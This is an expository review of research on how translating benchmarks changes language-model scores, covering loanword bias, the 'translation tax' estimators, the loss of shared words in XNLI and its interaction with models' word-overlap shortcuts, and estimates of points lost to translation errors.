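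The team then measured the surprisal of both versions. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a text, so less predictable text has higher surprisal. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the native versions had higher surprisal in nine of the ten languages, even though the native words were generally more frequent than the loanwords in large text collections. Average surprisal per sentence rose from 152.2 with loanwords to 163.3 with native words in Russian, but only from 137.2 to 138.2 in French, and it fell slightly in Spanish.

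Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the models systematically prefer loanwords, but their method may exaggerate this preference. They added up the surprisal of every word, so longer sentences tend to have higher totals. Replacing "Isolation des Patienten" (isolation of the patient) with "Trennung des Patienten von anderen" (separation of the patient from others) adds two words. The loanword versions are also original sentences, whereas the native versions are edited, and some of the edits are clumsy, such as replacing "arzneimittelresistent" (drug-resistant) with "arzneimittelwiderstandsfähig". Replacing native words with other native words would have shown how much of the difference comes from editing alone.

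Translation into English gave a similar result. The translation model NLLB did worse on the native versions than on the loanword versions in all ten languages. Its score on the quality metric COMET fell from 0.70 to 0.64 for Northern Kurdish and from 0.79 to 0.74 for Russian, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 for the other languages. Some of the original sentences may have been in NLLB's training data, which would have given the loanword versions an advantage.

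The bias also appears in automatic metrics that people use to check translated tests. Ahmadi and colleagues had several metrics score the two versions as translations of the same English sentence. On three metrics with a 0-to-1 scale, the loanword version scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher on average. This difference is small, but so were many of the differences between DeepL, Google Translate and ChatGPT in the EU20 quality study. A developer who chooses between translations by such a score could favour borrowings without noticing.

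A model can handle a loanword well without identifying it as one. Sousa Silva and Ahmadi gave three language models sentences from ConLoan and asked them to list the loanwords. Average F1 across ten languages was 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.23 for Llama 3 8B. Gemini did best on Chinese (0.70) and worst on German (0.17). When the prompt ruled out code-switches, the models stopped listing some English words, but they also tended to reject "deal" as a loanword in French. They often listed names such as NASA as loanwords.

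The low scores partly reflect disagreement about what a loanword is. One of the three prompts defined it as any word borrowed into the language at some point in its history. Portuguese "filosofia" fits that definition because it goes back to Greek, but Sousa Silva and Ahmadi count labelling it a loanword as a mistake. A smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.85 after training on 80% of ConLoan, which suggests that the annotators' decisions follow a pattern a model can learn from examples.

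The models tested could not reliably find the borrowings in a translated test, so someone who wanted to count or remove them could not rely on these models. Newer models may do better. These results do not show that models misunderstand questions containing loanwords.

### Why traces of English can help or hurt

English words in a question should help a model trained mostly on English, because they appear more often in its training data than their equivalents in the other language. Foreign wording should be harder for a model trained mainly on text first written in the test language, because such text contains less of it.

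In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these effects. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns with their English equivalents in Arabic, German, French and Chinese versions of Belebele, MMLU and XNLI. The table shows accuracy before and after the change for five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Arabic | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
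| Llama 3B | 37% → 45% | 35% → 38% | 43% → 45% | 42% → 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% → 48% | 50% → 54% | 52% → 55% | 46% → 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 47% → 52% | 51% → 53% | 56% → 57% | 56% → 55% |
| Llama 70B | 61% → 66% | 67% → 67% | 68% → 68% | 64% → 66% |
| Qwen 72B | 63% → 66% | 68% → 68% | 68% → 68% | 66% → 66% |

The weaker a model was in a language, the more the English nouns tended to help. Mistral 7B gained 13 points in Arabic. The two largest models gained nothing in German or French, but they gained 3 to 5 points in Arabic, where they were weaker. A translation that leaves many words in English can therefore make a weak model look better at the language than it is.

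Established loanwords would probably affect scores less than the English nouns that Mohamed and colleagues inserted, which readers of the test language might not know. French readers, for example, already know "deal", and the word appears in the text used to train French models. The inserted nouns also came from the English versions of the items, so they may have corrected some mistranslated terms, which would raise scores for a reason other than familiarity with English.

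Mixing languages can also lower accuracy. When the same team put Arabic, German, French or Chinese nouns into English questions, every model did worse, with Llama 70B losing 3 to 4 points. The study *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) covers 16 language pairs and reports an average drop of about 11% on mixed-language questions. Models did better on sentences that followed English grammar, but native speakers found sentences more natural when they followed the other language's grammar. A translation that stays close to English could therefore be easier for a model but less natural to a person.

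Respelling can also affect scores. *VakyArth* (2026) tests whether models understand what speakers imply in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Average accuracy was 76.5% in the languages' own scripts and 70.6% when the same questions were spelled in Latin letters. The effect varied greatly, with Qwen3-32B scoring 23 points higher in Malayalam script than in Latin letters and Command-A scoring slightly lower. The test respelled whole questions, so respelling a single loanword should matter much less.

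The evidence that foreign wording hurts is less direct. Kunz trained a small model on each of her 100-megabyte samples of native and translated English, then measured each model's perplexity on other native English web text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The model trained on native English had a perplexity of 29.1, while the models trained on translations ranged from 38.2 for text translated from Swedish to 79.4 for text translated from Upper Sorbian.

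Models predicted each other's training text better when their training texts had been translated from similar languages. This suggests that models adapt to the wording they are trained on, so a model trained on native text should predict translated wording less well. It may not answer fewer questions correctly, though, because an unusual sentence can still be easy to understand.

### The Translation Tax study

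Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to measure both effects in Chinese versions of English tests. They compare a model's score on a translated test with the score it would get on a natural Chinese version of the same items:

translated score − natural score = *TT* + *E*.

The "translation tax" (*TT*) is the effect of English cues that survive translation and help the model. *E* is the effect of distorted meaning, which normally lowers the score. If cues add 4 points and errors of meaning subtract 3, the translated score is only 1 point too high, which hides the two larger effects. Nobody can calculate *TT* directly because the natural version does not exist, so Lin and colleagues used four indirect estimators.

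| Estimator | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | GPT models on the original English and on English translated from the Chinese | +2.2 points for the original English |
| Annotation | ratings of English traces and the back-translation gap on each item | no usable result |
| Native control | translated Chinese MMLU and native Chinese exam questions | little difference for GPT models; two Chinese models much lower on the translation |
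| Rewriting | translated Chinese items and more natural rewrites | +10.3 points on "high-residue" items, −1.5 on "low-residue" items |

#### Back-translation and annotation

To test back-translation, the team took 228 items from MMMLU, the professionally translated MMLU, and 100 from Belebele. DeepSeek translated the Chinese versions back into English, and three GPT models answered both the original English and the back-translated versions. Averaged over items and models, accuracy was 2.2 points higher on the original, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Without GPT-5.4-mini, which gave no readable answer to about one in seven of the English MMLU questions, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and the interval included zero (−0.8 to 3.9).

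Even a clear gap would not show that English cues inflate Chinese scores, because two rounds of translation can damage an item's meaning and lower accuracy whether or not any cues are lost. The estimator could also miss inflation. Cues can raise the Chinese score only if they remain in the Chinese text, and many of those should also remain after translation back into English. If all of them did, the gap would be zero, however much they helped in Chinese.

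Lin and colleagues found two MMMLU items whose Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions. They noticed because the correct answers were in different positions. Both items were in high-school world history, and the sample contained only four items from that subject, so the fault may affect many more of its questions, though probably not the whole test. A Chinese question with its own correct answer can still be valid, but it can't be meaningfully compared with the English item in the same position. A filter for poor back-translations had already excluded both items from the main comparison.

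The annotation estimator was meant to have at least two bilingual people rate how strongly each item showed traces of English. Instead, a single language model rated 30 items, 26 of which had complete ratings. The original and back-translated scores were the same for 25 of those 26, so there was almost no score difference for the ratings to explain.

#### Translated and native questions

Lin and colleagues next compared scores on translated MMLU with scores on 545 Chinese questions from INCLUDE, a collection of exam questions originally written in the languages they test.

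| Model | Translated MMLU | Native INCLUDE | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 78.2% | +0.2 (−6.4 to +6.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 64.5% | +2.9 (−4.3 to +10.1) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.3% | 79.1% | +1.2 (−5.7 to +7.6) |
| DeepSeek | 76.7% | 84.5% | −7.8 (−14.3 to −1.5) |
| Qwen-Max | 72.7% | 85.1% | −12.5 (−19.0 to −5.9) |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2% | 57.2% | +4.0 (−3.7 to +11.5) |

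DeepSeek and Qwen-Max, two models optimised for Chinese, did much worse on the translated test than on INCLUDE. This would be expected if foreign wording hurts models trained on native text, but the two tests also contain different questions. INCLUDE draws on Chinese regional exams, and models built in China may know more about what those exams cover. GLM-4.5, also optimised for Chinese, did better on the translated test, though the difference could be due to chance.

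Three models are too few to establish a pattern for Chinese models in general, because chance in training can change results considerably. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained the same model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. Its average scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Most of the drop in the second run came from logic questions, on which the score fell from 56.2% to 35.6%. So the gap between a model's scores on two kinds of question can also depend partly on chance in training.

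#### Rewriting the same items

The fourth estimator compares two versions of the same questions. DeepSeek rewrote 119 translated MMLU items in more natural Chinese, with instructions to keep the meaning, difficulty and correct answer unchanged. Across five models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.1. It rose by 10.3 points on the items that Lin and colleagues call high-residue and fell by 1.5 points on low-residue items.

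The labels "high-residue" and "low-residue" are misleading because nobody measured how much English was left in the items. An item counted as high-residue if all three GPT models answered it correctly in English but at least one failed it in Chinese, and as low-residue if all three answered it correctly in both languages. A model can fail a Chinese item because of English-sounding wording, but also because of a mistranslation, a gap in its Chinese or chance.

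When items are chosen because a model failed them, some later improvement is likely by chance alone. Suppose that rewriting has no effect and that each of three models has an 80% chance of answering any item correctly on each attempt. Among the items that at least one model failed, average accuracy is 59% on the first attempt and 80% on the second, a gain of 21 points. Accuracy on the items that all three answered correctly falls from 100% to 80%.

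Real models answer more consistently than this, so the chance effect in the study should be smaller, but it goes in the same direction as the reported results. The GPT models had no room to improve on the low-residue items. A better check would look only at DeepSeek's and Qwen-Max's results on the high-residue items, because those items were chosen without using their answers. Choosing the items from one set of answers and measuring the starting score on a fresh set would also help.

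Some of the rewrites were flawed. GPT-4o approved all 119, but one of the researchers read 50 of them and found one that could not be answered because it had lost its list of numbered statements. A second reader rejected three more, including one that confused a half-sister with a stepsister and one with an added explanation that might hint at the answer. On the 46 items that both readers accepted, the average gain was 0.9 points. The gain on high-residue items was 12.5 points, with an interval from 0 to 28.1.

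Formatting also affected the results. In an earlier run, a programming error printed the option labels twice in the rewritten items, as in "A. A.", and rewriting appeared to affect Chinese and GPT models differently. The difference disappeared after the team corrected the error and excluded GLM-4.5, which gave a readable answer to only 34% of the corrected items.

Even if the whole 10.3-point gain were real, it would not show that traces of English inflate scores, because removing English cues that helped the models should have lowered accuracy. A gain means that the translated wording made these items harder, or that the rewriting corrected mistranslations or added hints. Subtracting a fixed "translation tax" from a model's Chinese score would therefore increase the error on such items.

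## How can a correct translation still distort a score?

Translators can translate every sentence of a test correctly and still change the scores, because a system's answer may depend on how closely the sentences in an item resemble each other. In the inference test XNLI, the standard example, translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so the two sentences of a pair probably shared fewer words than in English. In their 2020 paper, Artetxe and colleagues found that translating this way lowered models' scores by several points.

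### The shared-words shortcut

Most models tested on XNLI were trained on MultiNLI, a large English inference dataset of paired premises and hypotheses. Crowd workers read each premise and wrote hypotheses for it. Hypotheses that followed from the premise often reused its words.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261, so a model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a second crude rule could handle those.

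To find out whether models relied on matching words, McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS. In many of its pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow, as with "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The four models they tested, including BERT, recognised almost all the true entailments. On the other pairs, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT misjudged every pair in which the subject and object were swapped, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

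A model with this habit can also make the opposite error. If a hypothesis follows from the premise but uses different words, the model may answer "neutral", the label for pairs with neither entailment nor contradiction. Translating the premise and hypothesis separately creates more such pairs.

### How separate translation removes shared words

An invented pair shows how this happens:

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis words found in the premise |
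|---|---|---|---|
| English | The old car broke down near the station | The car broke down | 4 of 4 |
| Spanish, translated separately | El viejo coche se averió cerca de la estación | El auto se estropeó | 2 of 4 |
| Spanish, translated together | El viejo coche se averió cerca de la estación | El coche se averió | 4 of 4 |

Both Spanish hypotheses are correct translations, and the premise entails both. But a translator who has not seen the premise has no reason to prefer "coche" to "auto" or "se averió" to "se estropeó". When the premise and hypothesis are translated separately, they share only "el" and "se", which carry almost no meaning.

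In one German pair from XNLI, the premise uses "Depression" for the economic crisis of the 1930s, while the hypothesis uses "Weltwirtschaftskrise", the usual German name. The English sentences presumably both had "Depression". Long technical phrases are more likely to be translated the same way in both sentences, as in a French pair where both contain "services de partage de travaux" (work-sharing services).

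Translating the premise and hypothesis separately has less effect on other shortcuts. In MultiNLI, words such as "no", "not" and "never" in the hypothesis are a strong hint that it contradicts the premise. Conneau and colleagues found that in every XNLI language, a translation of at least one of these words was among the two best clues to contradiction. The clue doesn't depend on a matching word in the premise, so it remains however the premise is translated.

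### Training on translated text

If models lose points because the test is translated, training them on translated text should help. Artetxe and colleagues prepared three versions of the MultiNLI training set: the original English, English machine-translated into Spanish or Finnish and back, and the Spanish or Finnish translation itself. They translated premises and hypotheses separately. A premise that occurred several times received the same translation each time, so the translated sets contained no more distinct examples than the original.

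The team then trained RoBERTa, which handles only English, and XLM-R, which covers 100 languages. The table shows the models' average accuracy over all 15 languages on XNLI's 2,490 development items.

| Training text | RoBERTa, translate-test | XLM-R, translate-test | XLM-R, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 77.7% | 77.9% | 81.0% |
| English, via Spanish | 81.7% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
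| English, via Finnish | 82.3% | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| Spanish translation | – | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Finnish translation | – | 80.5% | 83.4% |

Every translated training set gave better results than the original. The middle column is the most surprising, because XLM-R was tested there on items machine-translated into English, yet it scored 2.6 points higher after training on Finnish translations than after training on original English. Whether the training text was translated mattered more than which of the two languages it was in.

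Training on translations does not seem to produce better models in general. On XNLI's untranslated English items, zero-shot XLM-R scored 90.4% after training on original English and 90.2% after training on Finnish translations.

As a further check, the team wrote a new inference test in Spanish. They took premises from five websites, including a newspaper, a celebrity magazine and a literature blog, and native speakers wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each. Professional translators and a machine translation system then each translated the 2,490 pairs into English.

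XLM-R scored 81.0% on the original Spanish test after training on original English, and between 80.8% and 81.4% after training on translations. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. On the professional English translation of the test, all the translated training sets raised scores, by 0.8 to 1.3 points for XLM-R and 1.6 to 1.8 for RoBERTa. Training on translations therefore helped only on translated tests, at least for this language pair.

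XLM-R trained on original English scored slightly higher on the machine translation of the Spanish test (78.5%) than on the professional one (77.5%). A machine may translate a word the same way in both sentences more often than a person does, which would preserve more matches, but the team did not test this.

### Signs of the shortcut in the models' answers

Two further analyses provide evidence that shared words cause much of the loss. In the first, the team used a set of English "stress tests", each targeting one weakness. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged but lowers the share of words that match the premise. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy.

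| Stress test | Trained on original English | Trained on English via Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 64.9% | 80.6% |
| Negation | 59.1% | 67.8% |
| Antonyms | 72.9% | 56.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | 65.7% | 57.2% |
| Length mismatch | 88.4% | 87.7% |
| Spelling errors | 86.5% | 86.6% |

Training on translated text made the model much less dependent on matching words, but much worse at detecting when a word had been replaced by its opposite. This is likely because, when the two texts in a pair are translated separately, differing words are often translations of the same original word. The model may therefore learn to ignore small differences in wording, even when they change the meaning, as when "cold" replaces "hot".

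In the second analysis, the team counted how often the models gave each label. A third of XNLI's pairs are entailments. Zero-shot XLM-R, trained on original English, predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs. In the other languages, it predicted entailment for only 27.0% of pairs on average and "neutral" for 37.8%. After training on English that had been translated into Finnish and back, the same model predicted entailment 33.1% of the time.

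The team then adjusted the models' bias toward each label until the predictions matched the true label proportions in every language. This raised RoBERTa's translate-test accuracy from 77.7% to 80.6% and XLM-R's zero-shot accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4%, more than half of the gain from training on translations. The models had therefore often ranked the pairs sensibly but set the threshold between entailment and neutral in the wrong place. The correction used the test set's true label proportions, so it helps diagnose the error but does not give a fair score.

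Both analyses fit the shared-words explanation well. But Artetxe and colleagues inferred the loss of matching words from the translators' procedure and the models' behaviour, so other effects of translation could explain part of the lower scores.

### What the finding changed

Researchers had interpreted the gap between a model's English and non-English XNLI scores as accuracy lost in moving to a new language. For zero-shot XLM-R trained on original English, the gap was 10.0 points (90.4% in English against an average of 80.4% in the other 14 languages). When the model was trained on Finnish translations, the gap was 7.3 points. Finnish is not one of XNLI's languages, so about a quarter of the apparent language gap disappeared without any training examples in the languages tested. Outright mistranslation may explain some of the rest. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages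 in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) found such errors in the Hindi and Urdu versions.

The results also showed that translate-train helps on XNLI mainly because the training text is translated, as the test is. Developers had assumed that it works because the model learns in the language of the test, but on the native Spanish test, XLM-R scored 81.3% after training on Spanish translations and 81.1% after training on Finnish ones. The match between translated training text and translated tests could explain why the advantage of translate-train in *XNLIeu* was smaller on the native Basque test than on the translated ones.

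Some gains credited to data augmentation (adding varied copies of the training examples) probably had the same cause. In 2019, Jasdeep Singh and colleagues improved XNLI scores by replacing parts of the English training pairs with translations, and concluded that the extra variety helped. But a premise in one language and a hypothesis in another share few words, so this method also tends to make a model rely less on word overlap. The 2020 experiment produced similar gains without adding any examples.

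Translate-test had lost the most accuracy, because its items are translated twice, out of English by people and back into English by a machine. Its best published score on the XNLI test set had been 77.8%. Training on translated text and correcting the label preferences raised the score to 82.1%, only 0.8 points below the team's best zero-shot result.

The finding also means that close agreement between scores on human and machine translations does not show that either matches scores on a test written in the target language. Choenni and colleagues found negligible differences between models' scores on human and machine translations of XNLI and three other tests. However, their system also translated each sentence separately, so both versions of XNLI could have lost shared words.

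### Why question answering suffered less

Artetxe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two question-answering tests, XQuAD and MLQA, and found much smaller effects. In the zero-shot setting, XLM-R's average F1 on XQuAD was 79.0 after training on original English and between 78.7 and 79.5 after training on translated versions. On MLQA, it was 72.7 with the original English and between 72.2 and 72.9 with the translated versions.

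How these tests were made probably explains much of the difference. XQuAD's translators worked on each question together with its paragraph. MLQA took its paragraphs from existing texts in each language, and its question translators could see the sentence containing the answer. Both groups of translators could therefore use the same word for the same thing in the question and the paragraph.

Translate-test removes this advantage because a machine translates the question and the paragraph separately. In this setting, training on English via Spanish did help slightly on MLQA, raising RoBERTa's F1 from 61.8 to 62.4. Question answering differs from inference in other ways too, so this comparison alone cannot show how much the translation procedure matters.

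### Which version is distorted?

*Comparable Corpora* (2025) calls the lost overlaps "crucial" parts of the inference task and treats their disappearance as damage. Artetxe and colleagues point out that the loss could also count as an improvement. Researchers usually regard the link between shared words and entailment as a flaw in the English data, and translation partly removed it.

The English score is partly misleading because it includes entailments that a model recognised by matching words. But the lower translated score is not a pure measure of inference either. Translation removes this clue from the test, and a model that still expects entailments to share words predicts too few of them. That is part of the reason its score drops, and a small shift in its label preferences can recover much of the loss.

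When comparing languages, whether the test versions offer the same clues matters more than which version is better. If the English test has a useful clue that the Swahili test lacks, the model will look weaker in Swahili even if it understands both languages equally well.

In XNLI, translation mainly weakened a shortcut that models had already learned, which lowered their scores. Lin and colleagues cite the 2020 paper as evidence of the opposite effect, that translation creates shortcuts which models exploit, and they build on it to study inflated scores.

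### The 2023 return to translate-test

Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, tried to find out how well translate-test could work with more care. They used a newer translation system, NLLB, and changed one step after another. These are RoBERTa's average XNLI scores:

| Translation of the test | Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
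| Translations released with XNLI | original English | 76.8% |
| NLLB | original English | 79.9% |
| NLLB adapted to the task, sentence by sentence | original English | 80.8% |
| NLLB adapted to the task, premise and hypothesis together | original English | 83.8% |
| NLLB | original and round-trip English | 85.2% |
| NLLB adapted to the task, premise and hypothesis together | original and round-trip English | 85.9% |

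The third and fourth rows come closest to a direct test of separate translation. The team adapted both systems with the same text, but only one translated premise and hypothesis together, and its translations raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Part of that gain may come from context, which helps a system choose the right meaning of an ambiguous word. On MARC, where the model predicts a product review's star rating and has no second text to compare, the same change added only 0.1 points.

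Training on round-trip English, which has been translated into another language and back, helped even more. This time, data augmentation could also explain the gain, because the model saw 15 versions of every training example, the original and a round-trip copy through each of XNLI's 14 other languages. Joint translation added only 0.7 points on top of this, as one would expect if both methods largely correct the same problem.

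Translate-test reached 86.7% with DeBERTa, a stronger English model, while XLM-R scored 80.1% zero-shot and 84.3% with translate-train. Translate-test thus went from the weakest of the three methods on XNLI to the strongest. Replacing the released translations with those from NLLB, a better translator, added 3.1 points to translate-test but only 0.2 to translate-train.

The improvements were largest on XNLI. For RoBERTa, joint translation and round-trip training together added 6.0 points there, compared with 2.8 on XCOPA (causes and effects), 2.0 on PAWS-X (paraphrases), 1.9 on XStoryCloze (story endings), 1.5 on MARC and 0.1 on EXAMS (school exam questions).

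Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues also estimated how much of a model's loss comes from the mismatch between original and translated text, as opposed to information that the translation destroys. They sent both the English training set and the English test through a round trip and calculated

mismatch = (A − B) / 2 and information lost = (C − A) / 2.

Here A is the accuracy when both the training and test text are round-trip translated, B is the accuracy when only the test text is, and C is the accuracy when neither is. They divided by two because a round trip involves two translations, which they assumed do equal harm. If C were 90%, A 86% and B 80%, the mismatch would lower accuracy by 3 points per translation and the lost information would lower it by 2. Of the six tasks they analysed, XNLI had the largest mismatch.

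A mismatch also occurs in tasks without sentence pairs, though its effect is much smaller than on XNLI. In *Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks*, Oh, Ko and Yun (2022) used MARC's reviews and a collection of news articles, both originally written in the languages tested. On reviews machine-translated into English, multilingual BERT averaged 56.8% accuracy after training on round-trip translations in the original languages and 56.2% after training on the untouched reviews. On untouched test reviews, it averaged 60.4% after training on the round-trip translations and 62.0% after training on the untouched reviews. Because the reviews are not paired, shared words cannot explain this reversal, so the general style of translated text must also play a part.

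### Do large chat models still depend on shared words?

XNLI's items are still in use, sometimes under other names. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) reports that 1,047 of the 1,050 English pairs behind AfriXNLI, a test in 16 African languages, come word for word from XNLI. Whether the 2020 finding affects current scores therefore depends largely on the models.

Models like those of 2019 still rely on word overlap when developers train them in the same way. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT correctly answered about 10% of the word-overlap traps in HANS after standard training. Chat models vary more. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave several of them 3,000 HANS pairs of each kind without worked examples. On pairs where the words matched but the hypothesis did not follow, GPT-4 scored 100% and Llama 2 13B scored 42%. Their scores fell to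 73.5% and 6% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, as with the premise "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" and the hypothesis "The senators contacted the artists".

HANS measures whether word overlap leads a model to predict entailment where there is none. XNLI's translations create the opposite problem, true entailments with little word overlap, for which the evidence is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large models tended to score lower on inference datasets with less overlap, but those datasets also differed in sentence length and in how they were built, so overlap may not be the cause.

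*JustLogic* (2025), an English test of deductive reasoning since updated with newer models, suggests that strong models rely less on word overlap. A simple rule based on matching words and negation scores 71.8% on it, more than most of the models tested. On items where matching words don't help, GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3 70B grows from 24.2 to 34.1 points. If the same holds for translated tests, separate translation will lower weak models' scores more than strong models', making the gap between them look larger.

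The most recent evidence shows that Choenni and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that a model cannot learn a dataset's quirks if it answers from a prompt, without training on the task's own examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large models on new English inference pairs that none of them could have seen. Some pairs followed MultiNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, every model kept more of its advantage over guessing on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When they left only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models they tested this way.

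With the sentences intact, however, the same eight models scored 98–100% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 93–98% on the pairs without the usual clues. Each model's two scores differed by 0.8 to 5.0 points. Large models can thus use surface clues when they have little other information, but they rarely need them to understand a complete pair. The clues in this experiment were mostly words in the hypothesis, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave the role of word overlap open. If models depend on overlap to a similar degree, losing it in translation would lower a strong model's score by a few points at most. Testing current models on XNLI pairs whose sentences were translated separately, and on the same pairs translated together, would measure that drop directly.

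## How many points do translation errors cost, and do they change rankings?

In most studies that measured the loss, translation errors lowered a model's score on a whole test by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Models usually keep their order when their scores are far apart, but can swap places when their scores are similar. On one Basque test, the model that came last of three on the human translation came first on the machine translation.

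### What an error does to a single item

Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much a translation error lowers scores, using 651 pairs from EU20, each made up of an English question and its translation into one language. The pairs come from MMLU (237), GSM8K (215) and ARC (199). Eight language models with 5.6 to 111 billion parameters answered the questions in both languages, though GSM8K has results from only seven. This produced 4,993 observations, each recording whether the model was right in each language.

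The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the probability of a right answer to the translated question:

probability = σ(*b*₁*T* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃*E* + *C*)

- *T* is 1 if an annotator marked at least one error in the translation, and 0 otherwise.
- *S* is 1 if GPT-5.2 found a fault in the English original, and 0 otherwise.
- *E* is 1 if the same model answered the English original correctly, and 0 otherwise.
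- *C* adjusts for the target language, the test and the model.
- *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the weights that the regression estimates.
- σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

With GPT-5.2's error labels, *b*₁ is −0.41. A translation error therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(−0.41), or about 0.66. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a sound translation correctly, its odds are 1.5, and an error lowers them to about 1, or a 50% chance. A 90% chance falls only to 86%. The average drop over all the observations is 6.8 points.

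The team repeated the calculation with labels from three other language models and from the quality metric xCOMET-XXL. The table gives the average change in points when a translation contains an error, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the error labels | All items | Items the model solved in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −6.8 (−10.6 to −3.1) | −9.0 (−13.4 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6.7 (−10.4 to −3.2) | −9.6 (−14.1 to −5.5) |
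| Llama 4 | −7.5 (−12.5 to −2.7) | −10.7 (−16.6 to −4.9) |
| Mistral Large | −5.6 (−9.5 to −1.7) | −6.1 (−10.3 to −1.9) |
| xCOMET-XXL | −4.6 (−9.1 to 0.0) | −6.2 (−10.9 to −1.6) |

With the four language models' labels, the drop is 6 to 8 points on all items and 6 to 11 on items that the model solved in English. The drop is larger on solved items because a model that fails a question in English will probably fail it in translation too, whether or not the translation is good.

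Faults in the English originals were associated with a drop of about 3.5 to 3.8 points, but the intervals around those estimates include zero. Leaving these faults (*S*) out of the equation changed the estimated effect of translation errors by about half a point at most, so bad English questions do not explain that effect.

The results are still correlations. A passage that is hard to translate may also be hard to understand in the target language, even when the translation is perfect. The English answer only roughly controls for this difficulty, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing. The equation also has no term for an item's length, and longer items offer more chances for errors.

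The labels are also uncertain, because the annotators often disagreed about where the errors were. GPT-5.2 matched professional translators much better than the others did. Random mistakes in the labels would make the estimated drop too small, while an annotator that tended to mark difficult items as faulty would make it too large.

*T* also gives a clumsy phrase the same weight as a reversed meaning. An average drop of 6.8 points could mean that most errors lower scores slightly, or that scores fall by 60 points on about one faulty item in nine and don't change on the rest. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because many of the errors in EU20 leave the question answerable.

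### The cost over a whole test

Thellmann and colleagues estimated the drop on a whole test by multiplying the drop on a single item by the share of observations with an error. With GPT-5.2's labels, that is 63% × 6.76 points, or about 4.3 points. For items solved in English, it is 62% × 8.98 points, or about 5.6 points.

Their appendix gives a lower estimate, based on predicting what each model would have scored if *T* were 0 for every item. With GPT-5.2's labels, the predicted gains were only 2.0 to 2.5 points, about half of 4.3. They were 1.1 to 1.4 points with Llama 4's labels and 3.6 to 4.6 with Mistral Large's.

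The lower GPT-5.2 figures also have confidence intervals that include zero, while the interval for the error effect does not. A single fit of the equation should not produce both results, because removing errors raises every predicted score whenever *b*₁ is negative, so the two calculations seem to use different fits. A loss of 2 to 4 points is a safer estimate for these labels than 4.3.

Either figure is well below the total gap between English and the translations. The models answered 73% of the English questions correctly but only 59% of the translated ones, a difference of 14 points. Comparing the three tests also suggests that errors are not the main cause:

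| Test | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in translation | Annotations that found a translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 78.8% | 60.7% | 40% |
| MMLU | 72.4% | 59.4% | 50% |
| GSM8K | 67.6% | 56.3% | 60% |

ARC had the fewest translation errors but the largest gap, about 18 points, compared with 11 on GSM8K. Most of the gap that translation errors don't explain may come from the models being weaker in the other languages, although a correct translation can also make a question harder.

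### Repairing the faulty items

Correcting the translations and testing the model again gives more direct evidence. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) did this in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* with 1,194 MMLU questions from three subjects. They translated the questions into Spanish with Azure Translator and with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 answered the English originals and both translations. The table shows how many it got wrong.

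| Subject | Questions | English | Azure's Spanish | ChatGPT's Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 47 | 65 | 66 |
| Philosophy | 311 | 43 | 66 | 57 |
| US foreign policy | 100 | 3 | 10 | 11 |

Across all questions, accuracy was 4.0 points lower with Azure's translation than in English, and 3.4 points lower with ChatGPT's. Losses in individual subjects ranged from about 2 to 8 points. Thellmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a 6–13% loss, which does not match these figures.

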